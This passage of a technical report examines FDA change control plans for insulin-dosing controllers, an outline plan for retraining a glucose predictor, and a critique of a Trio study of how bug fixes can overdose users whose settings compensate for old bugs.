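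Extra requirements could also push makers towards designs that are harder to check. To avoid documenting a patient model, a company might train a single network to go straight from glucose readings to a dose. That network would have no separate forecast to validate, but it could contain the same errors about insulin. Reviewers could still test it by giving it the same glucose history with different amounts of recent insulin and checking that it outputs a smaller dose when more insulin is active. They could also ask for its largest validated dose, which is sensible to ask for with any learned controller.

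## Changing a cleared controller: FDA change control plans and tests of updates

After clearance, makers fix bugs in their controllers, support new sensors and move the software to other phones. They may also want to retrain any learned model in the controller on newer records. In the US, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Since the end of 2022, makers have also been able to ask the FDA to review some changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Two insulin controllers, CamAPS FX and Control-IQ+, have such plans, but neither plan describes retraining a model that sets doses.

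### Section 515C and the guidance

Congress created these plans by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. Both controllers came to market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker normally has to file a new 510(k) for each significant change, but it files nothing further for a change that follows the plan. The law has a parallel rule for devices that need premarket approval, the stricter route for the highest-risk devices. FDA staff said in a webinar that section 515C applies to every type of device, with or without AI.

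The changed device must keep its intended use and, on the 510(k) route, stay substantially equivalent to the older device. The FDA can require performance tests for each change, and can require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan without a new submission, the device is legally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

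Section 515C also limits how far unreviewed changes can spread between products. Suppose company A changes its controller three times under a plan, and company B then wants clearance for a similar product. B has to compare its product with the version of A's controller that the FDA reviewed, before the three changes. B can compare it with the newer version only after the FDA has cleared a later submission that includes those changes.

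The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with a new edition of the same title. The new edition recommends the same three parts for a plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that it also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which has the same three parts under slightly different names. The forum's document is not binding, and some countries do not accept such plans.

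### The three parts of a plan

In the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change. The December 2024 edition advises makers to keep the list short and include only changes specific enough to test. For each change, the maker states whether software or a person will make it, whether every device will receive the same change, and how often updates will happen. With a glucose predictor, staff can retrain one network and test it before sending it to all wearers. If the network instead keeps learning on each pump, every wearer soon has a different model, and nobody can test them all. The FDA will consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and suggests that makers set boundaries on them.

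The modification protocol covers the rules for data, the retraining method, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the release procedure. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If a network detects 80% of low-glucose episodes and each new version may be up to five percentage points worse than the one before, detection could fall to 55% after five updates even though every version passed the comparison with its predecessor.

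If a change misses its criteria, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is sensible because a test can fail due to a corrupted file, but a maker could misuse the exception to keep testing until a change passes.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. For example, a plan might allow both a new sensor and a retrained network. If the new sensor reads 10 mg/dL higher than the old one and the retrained network forecasts 10 mg/dL higher, each change might pass alone, but together they would make a controller act as if glucose were 20 mg/dL higher than it is. For a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, that is 0.4 units too much in a single correction.

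Only one of the six worked examples in the December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance concerns how to treat a patient. It describes software that recommends ventilator settings, and a plan to retrain it for patients with a particular condition at individual hospitals. The maker tests the new version against patient outcomes and adverse events. It can release the update without a new submission if it follows the protocol, but not if it has to judge the results by a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, even though the plan listed the change. Because a clinician enters the settings, the example does not show that the FDA would accept a similar plan for a closed-loop device.

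### The plans for CamAPS FX and Control-IQ+

In May 2024, the FDA cleared the CamAPS FX app along with a change control plan for adding compatible insulin pumps and glucose sensors. The indications for use, attached to the clearance letter, refer to the user manual for the list of supported pumps and sensors, so the maker can add a device without changing the indications.

Engineers can specify most of the tests for a new pump in advance, because the dosing calculation stays the same. They have to show that the pump delivers what the app commands, reports what it delivered, and switches to its fallback when the connection drops. A new sensor is a bigger change because the controller bases its doses on the sensor's readings, including any errors in them.

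Control-IQ+'s change control plan covers only labelling. According to the 510(k) summary, once the FDA clears a compatible pump, Tandem may update the controller's label to list the insulins cleared for both the pump and the controller. Tandem then sends users the new guide or emails them to say they can use an additional insulin.

In the same submission, Tandem supported the addition of Lyumjev with a clinical study but did no new software testing. Its comparison with the previous version lists only the compatible insulins as different. The FDA therefore reviewed patient data for the new insulin even though the software was the same. The change control plan covers only the label changes that follow a clearance.

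The summary mentions the plan's test methods and validation requirements but does not list them. This omission matters little for a label, but for a retrained network, outside experts would need to see the acceptance criteria to judge whether the plan was safe. The FDA recommends that makers summarise these criteria in public documents, but lets them leave out trade secrets.

Two plans are too few to show what the FDA would accept. Makers of other insulin controllers may have agreed on broader plans with the FDA, and pumps and sensors can have their own plans.

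### An outline plan for retraining a glucose predictor

The invented glucose network from the discussion of FDA's credibility framework runs inside a pump for adults with type 1 diabetes, and the company has validated it for corrections of up to 4 units of one insulin. A plan to retrain it might look like this.

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | New weights for the same network, at most twice a year, with the same version for all wearers |
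| Data rules | Fixed criteria for including records, and no person in both the training and test data |
| Low glucose | Must detect lows no more than 5 percentage points less often than the original and the latest version |
| Dose response | May underestimate insulin's effect by more than 20% in at most 1% of wearers |
| Shadow execution | Two weeks beside the old version in 1,000 wearers, with staff examining every large difference in dose |
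| Release | 1,000 wearers for four weeks, then everyone |
| Rollback | Return to the old version if time below 54 mg/dL rises by more than a set amount |

The data rules have to account for the network's influence on new records, which after the first release come from people whose doses it helped determine. The company would therefore be retraining on data confounded by its own product, and those data would still include few doses unlike the ones the controller already gives.

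The rules should also limit how often the company can use the same test data. Suppose a network that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the company tries ten such networks, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The plan could fix the number of attempts or require new test data after each one.

Tests at low glucose need enough episodes to reveal a drop in detection. If a network detects 80% of lows and the test data contain 400 independent episodes, the standard error is 2 percentage points, small enough to reveal most drops of more than 5 points. With 32 episodes, the number of post-bolus lows in one of Namazi and Shakeri's test sets, the standard error is 7 points, and a 5-point drop would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. A company with thousands of wearers could collect 400 episodes, but it should set separate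 targets for lows after boluses, because a pooled figure would hide how well the network detects them.

The dose-response test is the most important and the most expensive. It uses the supervised study of randomly varied doses from the original validation. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of wearers exceed the 20% limit, the study would need about 300 people, none of whom exceed it. Each person's measured response to insulin does not depend on the network, so the company can use the same study to test later versions. It must never train the network on those results, and it would need a new study for a different insulin.

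Two weeks of shadow execution with 1,000 wearers and a decision every five minutes gives about 4 million comparisons between the old and new versions. If the doses differ by more than half a unit in 0.01% of these comparisons, staff have about 400 cases to examine.

Shadow execution cannot show how the new version would affect glucose, because the readings reflect the doses the old version gave. If the new version would have delivered two more units at noon, the 2 p.m. reading does not include their effect, and the new version bases its next decision on a patient state that its own doses would not have produced. Shadow execution therefore misses small errors that accumulate over a day, so the plan also needs a limited release.

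The limited release is still small for detecting an increase in severe lows. A thousand people using the network for four weeks is about 77 person-years. At the Control-IQ+ study's rate of 6.6 per 100 person-years, a safe version would average about five severe lows, and one that doubled the risk would average about ten. Ten or more would occur about 3% of the time with the safe version and only about half the time with the riskier one. Time below 54 mg/dL would give an earlier signal, though it could miss a few large overdoses.

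The FDA asks makers whether they will have criteria for rolling devices back to an earlier version. For a controller, rollback is safest in the first weeks. After several months, wearers may have changed their settings to suit the new version, and a rollback would be another sudden change. The plan should treat a late rollback as an update that needs its own tests.

Some changes would not fit this plan:

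- **New groups of wearers.** Children or pregnant women would need their own data and, for this product, a change in its intended users.
- **A new insulin.** Control-IQ+ needed a clinical study for Lyumjev even though its software stayed the same.
- **Larger corrections or no meal entries.** Either would use the network for decisions that nobody has validated.
- **Learning on each pump.** The tests above cover one network, whereas this would create thousands.
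- **Abilities that turn up unexpectedly.** In another FDA example, a retrained alarm for unstable patients turns out to predict instability before it starts. The maker needs a new submission to claim this.
- **Fixes for unknown bugs.** A plan has to list specific changes, and nobody can list a bug before finding it.

### Should the FDA clear a plan like this?

A change control plan would let makers update their controllers faster. The FDA took 68 days to review the Control-IQ+ submission, from 14 March to 21 May 2025. At that pace, submitting two retrainings a year would mean more than four months of review. If every improvement needs a submission, a company may keep an outdated network in use for longer than it should. IMDRF similarly says that such plans may lead makers to adopt changes they had put off because of cost. It also expects faster updates to improve health outcomes, but gives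 no data to support this.

The time savings may be modest for a dosing model, however, because a plan removes the wait for review but not the work of collecting evidence. Tandem's Lyumjev study included 13 weeks of treatment, which was longer than the review even without recruitment and analysis. The IMDRF also warns that preparing a plan takes time and can delay the first submission, and suggests adding the plan to the first change submission instead.

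A better argument for a change control plan is that the company must give the FDA its acceptance criteria before it knows the results. Without a plan, the company can train a network, see that it does worse at low glucose, and then argue that the difference is unimportant.

The main argument against releasing retrained networks under a change control plan is that nobody at the FDA would see the results before patients received the new network. Retraining can change every output, and the company will find only the errors that its tests cover. Under a plan with criteria only for forecast error, a company could have released the plain network that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, which forecast the next reading best but predicted the effect of insulin incorrectly. Few people would have thought to add a dose-response test before researchers found this problem, and there may be other problems that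 no current test covers.

Whether a change control plan is acceptable depends mostly on the dose-response data. If the company has measured how several hundred people respond to randomly varied doses, it can check each new version of the model against those measurements, which retraining does not change. In that case, it is reasonable to allow occasional retraining of one shared network. Without those data, a plan would mainly let a company release faulty updates faster. The case for learning on each pump is much weaker, because a wearer's own records are confounded and one person has too few episodes of low glucose to test the result.

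### When a correct fix gives too much insulin

Even an update that passes every accuracy test can be dangerous, because people adjust to the software they have. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* studies this problem in Trio, an open-source AID system. Trio's users tune many settings over weeks and months according to how the system behaves, so if it has a bug, they adjust their settings to compensate for it without knowing it.

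Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and a bug makes the controller deliver only 70% of the dose it calculates. The person's glucose is 250 mg/dL and the target is 110.

| | Sensitivity setting (mg/dL per unit) | Calculated dose (units) | Delivered dose (units) | Final glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug present, correct setting | 50 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 152 |
| Bug present, setting adjusted by the user | 35 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 110 |
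| Bug fixed, setting unchanged | 35 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 50 |

The user notices that corrections fall short and lowers the sensitivity setting until they work. The maker then fixes the bug, but the user's setting still compensates for it, so the next correction causes clinically serious hypoglycaemia.

For a bug this simple, the maker could divide each person's sensitivity setting by 0.7 during the update. A setting of 35 would become 50, and everyone would receive the same doses as before, whether or not they had adjusted to the bug. Few real bugs reduce every dose by the same share, so this kind of conversion is usually impossible.

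### Three classes of bug

The Trio researchers found many bugs while rewriting Trio's dosing algorithm from JavaScript into Swift. They sorted the bugs by the kind of calculation where the error starts, regardless of severity.

Factual bugs affect quantities that have a right answer. The main example is insulin on board, which the software calculates from the record of recent doses. The researchers fix these bugs immediately, even if users have adjusted to them, because every later calculation depends on the result.

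Heuristic bugs affect estimates without a single right answer, such as insulin sensitivity, meal absorption and glucose forecasts. The researchers mostly kept these bugs in the new version and planned to correct them gradually, with simulation and monitoring. A sudden correction to a sensitivity estimate could double or halve a person's insulin.

Computational bugs come from rounding. Trio keeps the current background rate unless the new one differs by more than 20%. If the current rate is 1.0 units an hour and the new one is 1.2, a tiny rounding error in the upper limit can determine whether the pump stays at 1.0 or changes to 1.2. The researchers saw differences of 20% or more between versions whose calculations were mathematically identical. They now use exact decimal arithmetic almost everywhere.

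The classes are useful, but the rule for factual bugs conflicts with the study's warning. The bug in the table above could easily be a factual one, and fixing it at once causes the overdose. The researchers argue that adjustments to wrong facts are fragile. That is a good reason to fix the bug, but not to fix it without warning users or checking their settings.

### 736,480 shadow runs from eight users

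From March to December 2025, the researchers ran both versions on the same live inputs in eight Trio users, but the new version did not affect insulin delivery. They recorded the full inputs whenever the outputs differed by more than a set threshold. The algorithm's four parts ran 736,480 times in total.

| Part of the algorithm | Runs | Runs that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin on board | 328,146 | 1,420 (0.43%) |
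| Insulin sensitivity | 29,527 | 360 (1.22%) |
| Dosing decision | 184,765 | 134 (0.07%) |
| Meal absorption | 194,042 | 17 (0.01%) |

A single bug that dropped some pump events from the record caused 99.7% of the differences in insulin on board. In 95 runs, the corrected figure had the opposite sign, so one version showed too much active insulin and the other too little. The researchers consider such a change clinically meaningful because the algorithm adds insulin when it calculates a shortfall.

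In one case, Trio had stopped background insulin, but the bug made the old version lose the record of this and assume that the pump had delivered the usual amount. Counting insulin that was never delivered made insulin seem less effective, so the old version underestimated the person's sensitivity to it. In a simulation that started from this case, the old version later gave half a unit more insulin than the new version.

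In another case, the two versions had slightly different figures for active insulin. A difference of less than 1 mg/dL in one intermediate value led them to use different starting points for a meal forecast. The old version forecast 223 mg/dL, compared with 140 mg/dL for the new one, and gave a larger dose to someone whose meal was nearly absorbed. Small changes in input can cause large changes in dose, so a low average difference between two versions is weak evidence that they are equivalent.

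The evidence is smaller than the number of runs suggests. If the system makes one dosing decision every five minutes, 184,765 decisions cover about 640 days, or less than two person-years across eight people. At the Control-IQ+ rate, about 0.1 severe lows would be expected in that time. The runs are also not independent, because one missing pump event can affect many calculations in a row. If each part of the system received identical inputs in both versions, as the description suggests, the 134 differences in dosing decisions do not include doses that would have changed because of a corrected insulin figure.

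The bugs were also too rare to test the study's central concern, because users have little to adjust to when a bug changes fewer than one calculation in 200. The shadow runs show that the rewrite closely matches the old software, but they include no case in which fixing a bug harmed or protected someone who had adjusted to it. For evidence of that danger, the researchers rely on earlier work, including the University of Virginia's trial of digital twins.

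### Thirty simulated patients

To see the effects on glucose, the researchers ran both versions in simglucose, which uses the 2008 UVA/Padova equations. They first tuned the 30 virtual patients' settings to the old version, to imitate how users adapt, then tested both versions with those settings and the same meals and sensor noise.

Time in range was 84.9% with both versions. The Glycemia Risk Index, which combines low and high glucose into one score where higher is worse, was 23.5% for the new version and 23.9% for the old. The versions differed most in children, whose glucose values differed enough to matter clinically 0.03% of the time.

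The simulation modeled users' adaptation in only one direction. The researchers raised a patient's sensitivity setting if glucose was below 70 mg/dL more than 4% of the time, and otherwise left the default. Raising it reduces insulin, so every adjusted patient became safer. The users in danger are those who have lowered the setting to get more insulin from a faulty system, as in the table above, and no virtual patient had done this. The researchers also note that the simulation does not naturally trigger all the bugs they fixed, which partly explains why the results are so similar.

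### Replaying the worst mismatches

The researchers therefore started a second simulation from the 100 largest mismatches between the versions in insulin on board and the 100 largest in insulin sensitivity. From each mismatch, they ran both versions forward for 24 hours, the longest period that Trio looks back over, with 20 glucose traces based on real users' records. This gave more than 550,000 pairs of glucose values for each type of mismatch, and at least 99% of the pairs were close enough to pass.

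In this replay method, the researchers first estimate everything other than insulin that moved the user's glucose:

added glucose = change in glucose + active insulin × sensitivity setting

The replay gives both versions the same estimated added glucose and lets each choose its own insulin. The argument for this method is that errors in the glucose estimate affect both versions equally, so the comparison remains fair. This holds for the added glucose but not for the extra insulin that one version delivers. The replay converts that insulin into a fall in glucose using the user's own setting, which may be wrong because the user has adjusted it to compensate for a bug.

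In the invented example, the person's true sensitivity is 50 and the setting is 35. After the fix, the controller gives 4 units, and real glucose falls by 200, from 250 to 50. The replay predicts a fall of only 4 × 35 = 140, to 110, so the update would pass even though it causes an overdose. The method is therefore least reliable for the users who have adapted most.

The replay also assumes that doubling the insulin doubles its effect. The researchers acknowledge that the replay cannot represent the body's response to severe hypoglycaemia and does not simulate catastrophic failures.

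### The 99% margin

The researchers call two versions clinically equivalent if at least 99% of paired glucose values fall in zones A and B of the Parkes error grid. Experts designed this grid to judge glucose meters by how much the difference between two readings would matter to a person with diabetes. Differences in zones A and B have little or no clinical importance.

Pooling all the readings can hide a few very bad days. In the replay of insulin-on-board mismatches, 1% of the 558,144 pairs is about 5,600 readings, or more than 19 full days out of roughly 1,900. The new version could pass even if it produced dangerously different glucose throughout those days. A separate limit on each user's worst day would be a stricter test, as would a limit on low readings alone.

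The simulation's second margin is a difference of at most 10 points on the Glycemia Risk Index. The researchers acknowledge that this margin has no precedent and set it at half the width of the index's 20-point risk categories. It is wider than the gap between the virtual adults and adolescents, who scored about 14 and 21 with the new version. The measured difference was only 0.4 points, so a much tighter margin would have given the same result here. But a company that adopted the 10-point margin in a change control plan could release a noticeably worse controller.

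The team tested its own rewrite against limits it had chosen, and one of the six authors is affiliated with Trio. The team has released the code and replay tools, so others can repeat the work. The bugs probably matter beyond Trio, because the team found all eight insulin-on-board bugs in OpenAPS and seven in iAPS, two other open-source systems. It also expects similar bugs in AndroidAPS and Loop, which calculate insulin on board differently, but could not confirm them.

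Testing the danger directly would require people who have adapted to a frequent bug. Researchers could estimate each person's insulin sensitivity from a few supervised doses and compare it with the person's setting. Anyone whose setting is far below the measured value would be at risk from a fix, and the maker could correct the setting when it updates the software. The FDA already asks makers to describe how an update will affect existing users, so a company could add this check to the release procedure in its change control plan.
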